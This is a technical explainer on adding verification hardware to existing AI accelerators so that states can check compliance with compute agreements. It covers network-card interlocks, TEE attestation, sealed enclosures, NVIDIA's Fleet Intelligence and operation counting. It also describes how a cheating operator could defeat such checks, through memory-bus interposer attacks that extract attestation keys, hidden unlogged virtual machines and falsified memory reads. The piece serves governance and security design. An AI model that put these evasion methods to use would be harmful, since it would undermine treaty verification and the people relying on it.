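# Adding verification hardware to existing AI chips: external interlocks, plug-in modules and sealed enclosures

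## How an AI server is built and where verification hardware can be attached

Verification hardware for AI chips lets one party check how another uses its computing power. Developers train and run nearly all advanced AI systems on accelerators, specialized chips such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which data centers use by the thousand. Researchers who study AI agreements have settled on checking these chips because inspectors can count, seal and visit them, which is much harder to do with code or data. However, most chips now in use have few features that support verification. A retrofit is verification hardware added to an accelerator or its server after manufacture, without changing the chip itself.

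If two states agree not to train models beyond a certain size, each would gain by cheating while the other complied, and both know it, so neither will rely much on the other's reports. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the party that has to show its compliance the Prover and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. In a mutual agreement, each state is both. The Prover cannot give the Verifier unrestricted access to its machines, because they also hold its best models and perhaps its military work. The chips are already in place, and replacing them with new designs would take years. Harack and colleagues think that hardware outside the chip might need only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. That estimate is optimistic, and they concede that the difficulty, cost and time of a large rollout are open questions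 for their own scheme, which would put checking hardware into the network.

### From the die to the building

What an added device could do depends on where in the server it sits. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation accelerators, is a good example because NVIDIA (2024) gave the rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs. The rack's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is now in full production and follows the same general plan.

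The die is the innermost part, the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits. Logic on the die could monitor and block any operation, and an attacker would find signals inside a chip very hard to reach. But nobody can add circuits to a finished die. At most, an outsider might add new code to the small control processors already there. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 of these on each GPU (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

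High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the die, in the same package, and holds the model's weights and working data. Access to it would let a device check claims about a model's architecture, or save snapshots for an auditor. There is no room to insert anything between the die and the memory, but a device elsewhere in the server can read HBM through direct memory access, which NVIDIA supports for third-party hardware. Direct memory access lets one component fetch data from another without involving the processor. Petrie and Aarne see two weaknesses in this method. The reads pass through several other components, which a skilled attacker might rig to return false data, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which shields data from whoever runs the machine, blocked such reads when they wrote.

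The accelerators sit on a circuit board. Each board in the GB200 carries two accelerators and one host processor, and receives about 2,700 watts through 12-volt connectors (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024, *GB200 Hardware Architecture*). A sensor at the connectors could record the power draw, which gives some indication of the kind of work in progress. A switch there could provide a crude but complete form of blocking by turning the board off.

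The next possible attachment point is the scale-up network, which links accelerators within a server or rack. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, joins eight accelerators in a server built with H100s, the generation before Blackwell. In a GB200 rack it joins 72, using more than 5,000 copper cables and nine trays of switches. When developers split a model across chips, partial results can cross these links at every layer, so a device that monitored them could reconstruct much of the computation. But it would have to keep up with terabytes per second, and the cabling leaves no obvious place to plug it in. It is more practical to remove or slow links so that fewer chips can work as one.

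The host processor (CPU) runs the operating system and sends programs to the accelerators. Software on it could log every program and refuse to launch some, but the Verifier would need grounds to trust that software. Extra hardware is difficult to fit between the processor and the accelerators. The GB200, for example, puts them on one board, connected by a direct link of up to 900 GB/s (gigabytes per second) with no socket in between.

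Other components attach over PCIe, the standard expansion connection in servers. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a presentation by an NVIDIA engineer, shows eight bays for solid-state drives in each GB200 compute tray. Operators may leave some of these bays empty, and a verification device could go in one. The device would have only four PCIe lanes, compared with sixteen for each network card. It might be able to read HBM by direct memory access, but it could not block a computation, because the accelerators' own traffic does not pass through it. Vera Rubin trays still have similar drive slots, according to CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*.

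The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer, with its own network, that monitors fan speeds, temperatures and power draw. In the GB200 it sits on a plug-in module that nearly matches an industry standard called DC-SCM, so it is one of the easier parts to swap. A replacement could log power readings. It could also switch the server off, since operators use these controllers to restart servers. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that its data readings may be easier for an attacker to fake because the controller is off the main data path.

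The network card (NIC) connects accelerators to the scale-out network, which joins racks into a cluster. A training run that spans many racks sends data between them through these cards, so a card with checking logic could read, encrypt or drop the traffic. Such a card could be the starting point for an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving an accelerator must pass through. A network tap on the external cable could copy the traffic but not stop it. Neither device would have access to traffic that stays on NVLink inside the rack. Patel and colleagues count four separate networks in these systems, including a slower front-end network for storage and the internet, which runs at 25 to 50 gigabits per second per accelerator. A device on the scale-out network would miss any data that left through the front-end network.

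A full GB200 rack holds 18 compute trays and the switch trays, and draws about 120 kilowatts. Power arrives along a copper bar at 48 volts, and each tray steps it down to 12. A meter on the bar measures the total draw of the rack, and a meter on the building's electricity feed measures the total draw of thousands of chips. The building's total is enough to estimate roughly how many chips are busy. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the draw of a GB300, an upgraded Blackwell, at 2.12 kilowatts per chip including the equipment around it, so 10,000 of them would need about 21 megawatts. It is much harder to work out from the building's total what the chips are computing. The building's doors can also be sealed, cameras can be mounted on its walls, and cutting the feed stops everything inside.

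### How much data passes each point

A checking device has to keep up with the data it checks, and data rates vary widely between a chip's connections. According to NVIDIA's specifications, an H100 exchanges 3.35 TB/s (terabytes per second) with its HBM, 900 GB/s with other accelerators over NVLink, and 128 GB/s over PCIe, which also connects it to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne round the memory figure to 3 TB/s. Newer chips have more memory bandwidth. NVIDIA lists up to 576 TB/s for a GB300 rack, or 8 TB/s per chip, and 19.2 TB/s for a Rubin chip.

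| Per accelerator | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Network, both directions | 0.1 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |

The H100's network figure assumes the usual arrangement of one 400-gigabit card per chip. PCIe has also become faster. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a 1.8 TB/s link as seven times faster than sixth-generation PCIe, which implies about 256 GB/s for sixth-generation PCIe.

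So the network carries only 2 to 3 percent as much data as the memory does, in all three generations. Retrofits therefore tend to attach at the network end, where an outside developer might plausibly build a device that is fast enough. But this gap in speed is also their main limitation. A device that reads an H100's memory over PCIe receives 64 GB/s, half of the link's two-way total of 128 GB/s, so it needs about 1.25 seconds to copy all 80 GB. In that time the chip can move about fifty times the memory's contents, so the device can take samples but can't follow the computation step by step.

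### Four places to put verification

Petrie and Aarne sort the options by where the checks happen. Building the checks into the die or the circuit board gives the best access to data and the best protection, but it requires the manufacturer's help and a new generation of chips. Someone can also add hardware later. The checks can instead run in firmware, the low-level code inside each component, though many devices accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Or they can run as software on the host processor, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE isolates a program and produces an attestation, which is a statement about what is running, signed with a key in the hardware. Firmware and software are the quickest to deploy because they need no new parts, but they depend on the security the chips already have. That security has been improving. NVIDIA's protection covered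 only a single server in early 2025, but on Vera Rubin it extends across the whole rack.

Added hardware can be easier for the Prover to check than a leading-edge chip. A foreign device inside a data center could leak secrets or contain a hidden means of sabotage, and the Prover will want to rule that out. It can't do so with a leading-edge chip because, as Harack and colleagues note, any technique for examining the entire structure would destroy the chip. Most checking devices don't need leading-edge manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory, or take random samples apart. However, an attacker can detach an added part, or feed it false signals, far more easily than a circuit in the die. Added hardware also increases costs. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept 1 to 2 percent extra in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations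 demand it and 20 percent with top-level support.

### Proving what a chip did and limiting what it can do

A network tap, a power meter and a TEE all help to prove what a chip has done, but none of them prevents it from doing anything. A Prover can produce truthful TEE records one day and run other software without records the next. The Verifier would notice only if it knew the chip existed and expected records from it for every hour. A claim such as "we trained nothing larger than this" therefore depends on accounting for all the chips, including idle ones, which no single device can do.

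To limit what a chip can do, a device must be on the data path or the power supply, or control the chip's permission to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would stop working unless they installed an approved update about every three months. This arrangement gives real power to whoever approves the updates, and states will probably find it harder to accept than an exchange of evidence.

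### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive protection

The Prover could defeat these measures by opening the box and rewiring it. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps traces of interference, such as a broken seal, that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects interference as it happens and responds by erasing its secret keys or disabling the chip. It needs sensors, and usually a battery to keep them working if someone cuts the power. The kind of cheating a Verifier expects determines which enclosure it needs.

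A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay undetected. Petrie and Aarne place companies under domestic regulation in this category and cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees took part. They also include a state that wants to appear to honor a treaty, though a state could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. Traces of tampering are enough to deter such a Prover if inspections are random and the cheating requires many machines. If the Prover has opened 1 percent of its units and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one opened unit is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If it has opened 5 percent, 60 inspections give about the same chance. These calculations assume that inspectors recognize opened units and that the Prover can't hide them by reporting them as lost. Random inspections are unlikely to catch cheating when a single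 machine is enough, as it may be for stealing a model's weights.

An overt adversary, such as a state that has decided to leave the treaty, breaks the rules openly. It sends the inspectors home and cuts the seals, so traces of tampering add nothing to what the Verifier already knows. It can then assign thousands of engineers to the problem and repeat whatever works across its whole fleet. To stop such a state, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker gets through. Erasing keys would protect secrets and stop the device from signing false statements, but it could leave the state with a working accelerator. Tamper evidence is still useful, because a state that leaves openly gives warning by doing so. Whether that warning is enough depends on how quickly the state could do something dangerous with its chips.

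### The flexHEG proposal

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal to combine these elements in one system. A small, auditable guarantee processor would observe an accelerator and check or enforce rules that the parties can update, and a secure enclosure would surround both. The concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A memo of August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two requirements. Any way of bypassing the check, even by sophisticated tampering, must permanently ruin the chip, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo sketched four layers: a secure processor, inputs that give it information about the workload, tamper detection with a means of disabling the chip, and a power source that works offline.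 Later that month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the proposal into an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which mentioned a parallel effort to build a demonstration unit for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. ARIA then commissioned the three-part series of 2025, which covers the overall concept, the technical options and the use of flexHEG in international agreements. The series loosened the memo's first requirement. Petrie and Aarne accept a tamper-evident enclosure where the aim is proof, and their plan for outside developers begins with one, which they expect to take 2 to 10 person-years to adapt from existing methods.

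## Software and firmware on chips already installed

Software can be installed without opening a server, so a device is worth adding only if it does something that software on existing chips can't. Recent processors and accelerators already contain secret keys and protected modes. Their makers built these for cloud customers, who want evidence that the company renting them a server can't read their data. A Verifier could use the same features to learn what the company ran.

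### From power-on to a signed record

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes secure boot, which keeps out code without an approved signature. When a chip powers on, the first code to run is stored in read-only memory on the die. It loads the firmware and checks the firmware's signature before handing over control. The firmware then checks the bootloader, which loads the operating system.

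Secure boot leaves no evidence for an outsider, so the chip also measures each boot stage. A measurement is a hash, a short number computed from the code that changes if any part of the code changes. The chip combines the hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If the register holds R and the next stage has hash h, the new value is H(R, h), where H is the hash function, so the final value depends on every stage and their order. A Prover that loads a forbidden program can't afterwards restore the value that the approved program would have produced.

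To make the measurement verifiable, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and certifies the signing keys derived from it. To request a report, the Verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement. The Verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The random number prevents the Prover from reusing an old report.

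The TEE also encrypts the program's memory while the program runs. On servers, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which holds a whole operating system. An accelerator has its own key and produces its own report, so someone has to combine that report with the processor's. Intel's Trust Authority checks the processor's report itself but forwards the GPU's to a verification service run by NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Trust Authority issues no result. States would probably not accept a treaty that depended on one American company's server, and they would want to run the checks themselves.

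So far the Verifier knows which program started, but not what it did. The parties would therefore agree on a program that keeps its own log. Gloria Z suggests software that records the computing resources each job uses and regularly adds a summary to a log that exposes later changes. The measurement covers the logging code, so the Prover can't remove that code unnoticed. But the measurement has to cover everything that affects the program's behavior, including settings the operator passes in at launch. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service and found that gaps in what was measured were a major source of vulnerabilities. Inspectors also need to confirm that the measured program was built from the source code they reviewed.

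### Confidential computing across many accelerators

The largest models don't fit on one accelerator, so the protection is of limited use unless it covers many at once. NVIDIA's H100 introduced a confidential mode for GPUs in 2023, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. Vera Rubin's protection covers a whole rack, including the host processors and the NVLink connections, so a very large model can now run inside one protected environment.

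In a training run across many racks, each rack would still have to attest separately, and the agreed software would have to encrypt the traffic between racks. Most chips in use are also older than Vera Rubin, so a Verifier that relied on these features would get much weaker coverage from installed chips than from new racks.

### Firmware licenses that expire

Firmware could stop a chip from working, which attestation can't do. In a scheme called offline licensing, the manufacturer would issue a firmware update containing a license check. A regulator, or the parties to a treaty, would sign a license that names one chip and sets a limit, such as a number of operating hours. The firmware would check the signature, confirm that the license is for this chip and compare the limit with a usage counter. Once the license ran out, the firmware would block new work or slow the chip down until the owner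 installed a new license. The owner could deliver the license by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

Expiring licenses are still only a proposal. The counter has to survive a loss of power, and the chip has to reject older firmware that lacks the check. The first update is also a problem for chips already installed. An owner who never installs it keeps a chip that works indefinitely, so inspectors would have to confirm the update on every chip. Only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, and NVIDIA is unwilling. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that NVIDIA opposes any requirement for switches that disable chips remotely without the user's consent. NVIDIA has also said that its GPUs contain none. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would not change this. The Center for AI Safety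 Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch.

### Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Neoclouds are cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*), so the requirement doesn't cover every foreign cloud operator.

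NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025 as an option. A few weeks before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that providers in Southeast Asia already had to enroll to be official partners. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

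The tool is software. NVIDIA's technical introduction describes it as a small program that the operator installs on each server. It sends readings such as temperature, power draw and utilization to NVIDIA's cloud service, and it can't change any settings. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* gives one command for installing it and another for removing it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also calls it software, but a summary line in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to mandatory "hardware installation".

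On Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, the tool does use hardware already in the chip. It collects measurements that the GPU has signed with its built-in key. NVIDIA's service compares them with reference values, daily or on request, and returns a pass or a fail. H100-generation chips run the tool without this check. The check applies only to systems outside confidential computing mode, so an operator would not get both kinds of evidence from the same machine at once.

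Passing the check shows that a genuine GPU has the expected firmware, but not what the GPU is computing. The utilization and power readings would be more informative, but they come through an operating system that the owner controls. NVIDIA mentions signatures only for the integrity measurements, so a dishonest owner could presumably falsify the rest. If the owner removes the program, the chip disappears from the records, and someone has to find out whether it was sold, broken or hidden. NVIDIA says it will keep checking customers' sites in person.

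The tool estimates location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a trusted server gets a chip's reply within a one-millisecond round trip, the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says such checks are accurate to about 50 miles and need only a software update.

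Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who with two colleagues compared five kinds of location check. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and checks based on signal delay met all four criteria, and inventory tools did not meet the security criterion. The group also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. Fleet Intelligence has features of both an inventory tool and a delay check. Its security probably depends on whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply, which NVIDIA's introduction does not specify.

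In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the key used to sign replies. A device in an approved building could then answer for a chip that is somewhere else. Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by small differences in its hardware, and in small tests their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy.

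### Attacks on the memory bus

The makers of TEEs designed them mainly to resist malicious software and left the physical security of the machine to the data center, which a Prover under a treaty owns. In 2025, researchers published several attacks that exploit physical access to the machine. In each, the attacker places a device called an interposer between a server's main memory and its processor. The data crossing this connection is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form, which an observer can use to recover secrets. SecurityWeek reported that two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. A third, TEE.fail, works on DDR5, which newer servers use.

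Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their device from secondhand equipment for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors and extracted secret keys from both. The Intel key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and with it they could sign false reports about any program. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running work on a GPU with no protection.

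Chuang and colleagues did not need to compromise the GPU, because the confidential virtual machine on the host processor ties the GPU's report to a particular server. Vera Rubin racks use NVIDIA's own Vera processor, which they did not test. Whether it would resist this kind of attack is unknown.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for their products, and SC Media reported that neither planned to issue mitigations. Intel also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on current processors with an update. Sakurai (2026) agrees in *TEE Anchor* that a fix needs new hardware. An earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. The processors now in data centers will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

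Until new processors arrive, Sakurai recommends keeping the machines in guarded buildings and proving which organization manages them. The organization signs a certificate for each processor's unique ID, and the Verifier checks that this ID matches the one in the attestation. In tests on Intel processors, this added about 5 milliseconds. It is a sensible defense for a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company's guards, but under a treaty the guards work for the Prover. Sakurai's analysis also explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. Gloria Z calls key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state in that position.

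### When such records are enough

Signed records could still be good enough for domestic regulation. A stolen key carries the ID of the processor it came from. If the regulator keeps a register of IDs, each key can only be used to falsify records from its own machine, so a company that wants to falsify the records of a thousand servers has to attack every one of them.

The strength of this argument depends on how much computing the company needs to hide. Gloria Z imagines a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that conceals 1 percent of its capacity, or 100 GPUs. In about 100 days the hidden GPUs would reach 10²⁴ operations, the stricter threshold in a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They would fit in 13 eight-GPU servers, which a few loyal employees could tamper with over a weekend. A run a hundred times larger would occupy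 all 10,000 GPUs for the same period, and the company would have to open 1,250 servers without anyone talking or an inspector noticing. So the records look adequate for domestic rules about the largest training runs, provided that inspectors also visit, but weak for rules with low thresholds. A state could do the same tampering at a secure site with staff who are used to keeping secrets.

### What added hardware would have to supply

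A Prover may not need a physical attack to hide 1 percent of its capacity. An attestation covers one virtual machine, not the whole chip. The operator can start a second virtual machine that keeps no log, and because the TEE isolates the two, the first can't record what the second does. To find this unlogged chip time, the Verifier needs measurements that bypass the Prover's operating system and don't rely on a key inside the Prover's server. Added hardware could take these measurements at the network cables or the power supply, or read the accelerator's memory through a server slot. It would also provide evidence about H100s and other older chips, whose built-in features are weaker.

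Sealed enclosures would only need to keep interposers away from the keys the chips already contain. If the seals held, states could use much of the existing attestation system with one another, though they would still have to trust the manufacturers that issue the keys. Stopping a chip without the manufacturer's cooperation is harder, and the most developed proposal starts with the network card.

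## The flexHEG interlock: a network card that checks what passes through it

Petrie and Aarne would put the checks in an interlock because a device beside the data path is easier to deceive. For example, the Prover could tamper with the components between a drive-bay module and the accelerator's memory so that the module receives false data. An interlock sits on the data path and inspects the same bytes that the next accelerator will compute with, so a Prover that substitutes false data spoils its own training run.

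The Prover could still scramble its data before it reaches the interlock and unscramble it on the other side. An interlock therefore gives better evidence of how much data moved, and between which chips, than of what the data meant. That evidence is still useful because a single accelerator mostly multiplies matrices whatever the job is, while the traffic between accelerators shows which of them are working together.

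An interlock can also block data. If everything that enters or leaves the accelerator goes through the interlock, the Verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's firmware or know much about its design. The chip's designer therefore has to share fewer secrets, and engineers can adapt the interlock to a new accelerator more quickly.

The interlock's main drawback is that its makers may have to upgrade it whenever the links get faster, whereas a passive sensor can stay in place for years. To limit the work, Petrie and Aarne would leave most of the networking circuitry unchanged. The guarantee processor would read data from a buffer on the path and control the encryption hardware, or, in a simpler version, only read the buffer.

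### Why the network card

An interlock could sit on the die, on a small chip next to it or in the HBM, but an outside developer could realistically build only a separate part on the network. Network cards are already replaceable, and the newer ones have most of the necessary hardware. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and an encryption engine, and handles up to 800 gigabits per second. A network card can also read the accelerator's HBM by direct memory access, and it is usually simpler than a host processor, so it has fewer places to attack.

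Amazon already does something similar for its own purposes. Its Nitro cards take over security-sensitive tasks from the host processor, which lets Amazon use the card as a hardware boundary between customers' virtual machines. Amazon also fits its own cards to NVIDIA's 72-chip racks and, according to Petrie and colleagues, plans to use them to encrypt all traffic between servers. The latest version, Nitro v7, carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as v6. Amazon uses it in its new Vera Rubin servers and plans to install another 2 million NVIDIA GPUs over the next two years, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). NVIDIA has described work with Amazon to combine the Nitro system with NVLink in racks for Amazon's own Trainium4 chips.

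So a company other than NVIDIA can put its own network card in NVIDIA's newest racks, at full speed and in large numbers. But Amazon owns the racks, is one of NVIDIA's largest customers and writes the cards' firmware. Under a treaty, Amazon would be on the Prover's side, and a Verifier would not accept records from a card the Prover had designed alone. The other large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware. Petrie and Aarne think these companies could probably switch to a flexHEG version, but at significant cost.

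### Forming an encrypted cluster

The interlocks have to recognize one another before they can check a calculation that spans many accelerators. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol that uses two kinds of encryption. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only the device's private key can decrypt it. This is slow, so the devices use it only to exchange session keys. A session key both encrypts and decrypts, and is fast enough for the bulk of the data. The protocol works as follows:

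1. The operator declares a network graph, which lists the devices by ID and states which of them may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and makes a list of the devices it needs to send to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a central authority that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on its outgoing link.
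5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it receives. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
7. The recipient loads the approved keys into the engine on its incoming link, which can then decrypt the data.

A device outside the graph cannot read the data it receives, so the keys determine which accelerators can work together. The same mechanism could cap the size of a cluster.

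The choice in step 3 between central approval and stored tables matters politically. Central approval gives an authority a record of every cluster before it starts and lets it limit time or bandwidth, but the authority could also refuse a connection for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Stored tables remove the need to ask permission, but someone, normally the manufacturer, has to supply them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors production could publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them.

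In AI workloads, one accelerator often sends the same data to many others, so the protocol gives each sender a single session key that all its recipients share. This saves work, but it also means that an attacker who extracts the keys from one device can read the traffic of every accelerator that sends to it and forge messages from those accelerators. To expose forgeries, each sender could occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent so far.

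Some network switches also add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through, which they can't do if the data is encrypted. These switches would need their own guarantee processors, so the retrofit would extend beyond the servers. The practice is likely to spread, because an industry consortium added such in-network calculations to its Ethernet standard for AI clusters in October 2026, according to *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (Kerner, 2026).

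### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne assume a standard encryption algorithm called AES-GCM. It uses a key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bytes, then combines each byte of data with a byte of the stream. The stream doesn't depend on the data, so the hardware can prepare it in advance and add almost no delay. The algorithm also produces a tag that reveals any change to the data. But if a device ever encrypts two messages with the same key and starting value, an attacker may be able to work out secret key material.

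Petrie and Aarne count operations to estimate how much computing power encryption takes. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about 4 operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. The tag adds about half as many again, for a total of 75 per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. The share of its computing power needed to encrypt a connection is the connection's bytes per second times 75, divided by 1.98 × 10¹⁵.

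| Connection | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 billion | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 billion | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

The report's formula for PCIe repeats the HBM figure of 3,000 billion bytes, which would give 11 percent again, but its stated result of 0.5 percent matches the correct figure of 128 billion.

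These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated hardware might do better, but they still support using the network card. Encrypting its traffic adds less overhead than the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate in ordinary circumstances, while encrypting NVLink adds more. Many network cards already have encryption engines, so the added overhead could be close to zero.

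For an interlock without enough encryption capacity, Petrie and Aarne describe a less demanding method that only detects changes. The sender attaches a tag to every block of data, but only some of the tags are real. Sender and recipient share a secret number that determines which tags are real, and the recipient checks a random selection of the real ones. This will probably expose an attacker who alters many blocks, but not one who alters only a few. The method doesn't keep the data secret, and they warn that it makes the security of the whole system much harder to assess.

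### Checking a declared calculation

The interlock now has a reliable record of which accelerators exchanged data, but most rules concern what the accelerators calculated. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to find that out.

- **Logs and audits.** The device stores hashes of the accelerator's memory at random moments. An auditor later asks the developer for the full contents, and for the code and data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. This is fairly simple to build, but it exposes the developer's secrets and takes up a lot of skilled engineers' time.
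- **Automatic classification.** Software guesses the type of workload from power use, memory use and traffic patterns. The developer doesn't have to change anything, but a determined Prover can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes.
- **A restricted framework.** Developers can reach the hardware only through approved software that lacks the forbidden functions. They have to adapt their work to its limits.
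- **A declared compute graph.** The developer declares each operation, and the guarantee processor checks that the accelerator really performed it.

Petrie and Aarne recommend the declared graph for an ambitious research project. A compute graph lists operations, such as matrix multiplications and data transfers, and shows which results feed into which later steps. A developer could declare the whole graph in advance. In Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025), a system would verify the plan for the entire cluster this way, and each processor would then check that its own part fits. But many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text to different parts of the network depending on its content, so a developer can't write out their whole graph beforehand. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne prefer declarations made as the operations happen.

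Suppose the host processor reports that the accelerator has multiplied matrix A by matrix B and stored the result as matrix C. The guarantee processor picks some entries of C at random. For each one, it reads the matching row of A and column of B from HBM, recomputes the entry and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations, while recomputing 1,000 entries takes about 16 million. If the accelerator had been doing something else, nearly every entry would be wrong. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, though they think a less powerful one might work.

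The scheme's weak point is that the guarantee processor reads the matrices by direct memory access, so the Prover can again try to return false data. The interlock's position on the network partly protects against this by giving it its own record of the data that went in and came out. The Prover would have to invent a false calculation that leads from the real inputs to the real outputs, and Petrie and Aarne list how difficult that would be as an open question. The accelerator may also overwrite a matrix before the guarantee processor has read it. Petrie and Aarne recommend measuring the exact timing of operations and memory changes on real accelerators before anyone relies on this scheme.

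Recomputation also tests only the operations the developer declares. As with attestation, the Verifier would need a separate measurement, such as one of power draw, to find undeclared work.

The records can also grow very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs 10 kernels (small programs) per second and that each kernel takes 1 kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then add a gigabyte to the graph every second, more than each device could store for long. Ten kernels per second is probably too low for a large training run, so the true volume could be much higher. The devices would have to summarize their records as they go, and Petrie and Aarne work out in detail how to do this for a count of operations.

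### Counting training operations across accelerators

Several laws and proposed treaties limit the number of operations used to train a model. A developer could get around such a limit by declaring that 80 percent of a data center serves customers while using the whole building for one training run. It could also describe the stages of a single long run as separate projects. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a count to the data, so that every result carries a record of all the computation that could have contributed to it.

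Each accelerator is first kept off long enough to clear its memory. Its interlock then creates a new session ID with a count of zero. The interlock keeps a log with one line for each accelerator whose work could have influenced the local data, and it sends the whole log ahead of any data that leaves. When data arrives with its own log, the interlock adds any new IDs to the local log and keeps the higher count for any ID that appears in both.

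The separate lines prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each device kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate lines, A receives a log listing 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. A has already counted its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

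Each line takes up about 30 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators takes about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. Sending the log over a 400-gigabit link would still take 0.6 milliseconds, which is a long delay for the short messages that some workloads send in large numbers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could combine the counts for groups of accelerators.

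When a result leaves the cluster, the interlock can sign a certificate that gives the count without revealing the details. Petrie and colleagues describe receipts that the devices combine step by step, until the only published claim is that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. A developer could also add up the receipts for all its work and compare the total with its data centers' capacity, to show that no chip time is left over for a hidden training run.

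#### Data from outside the cluster

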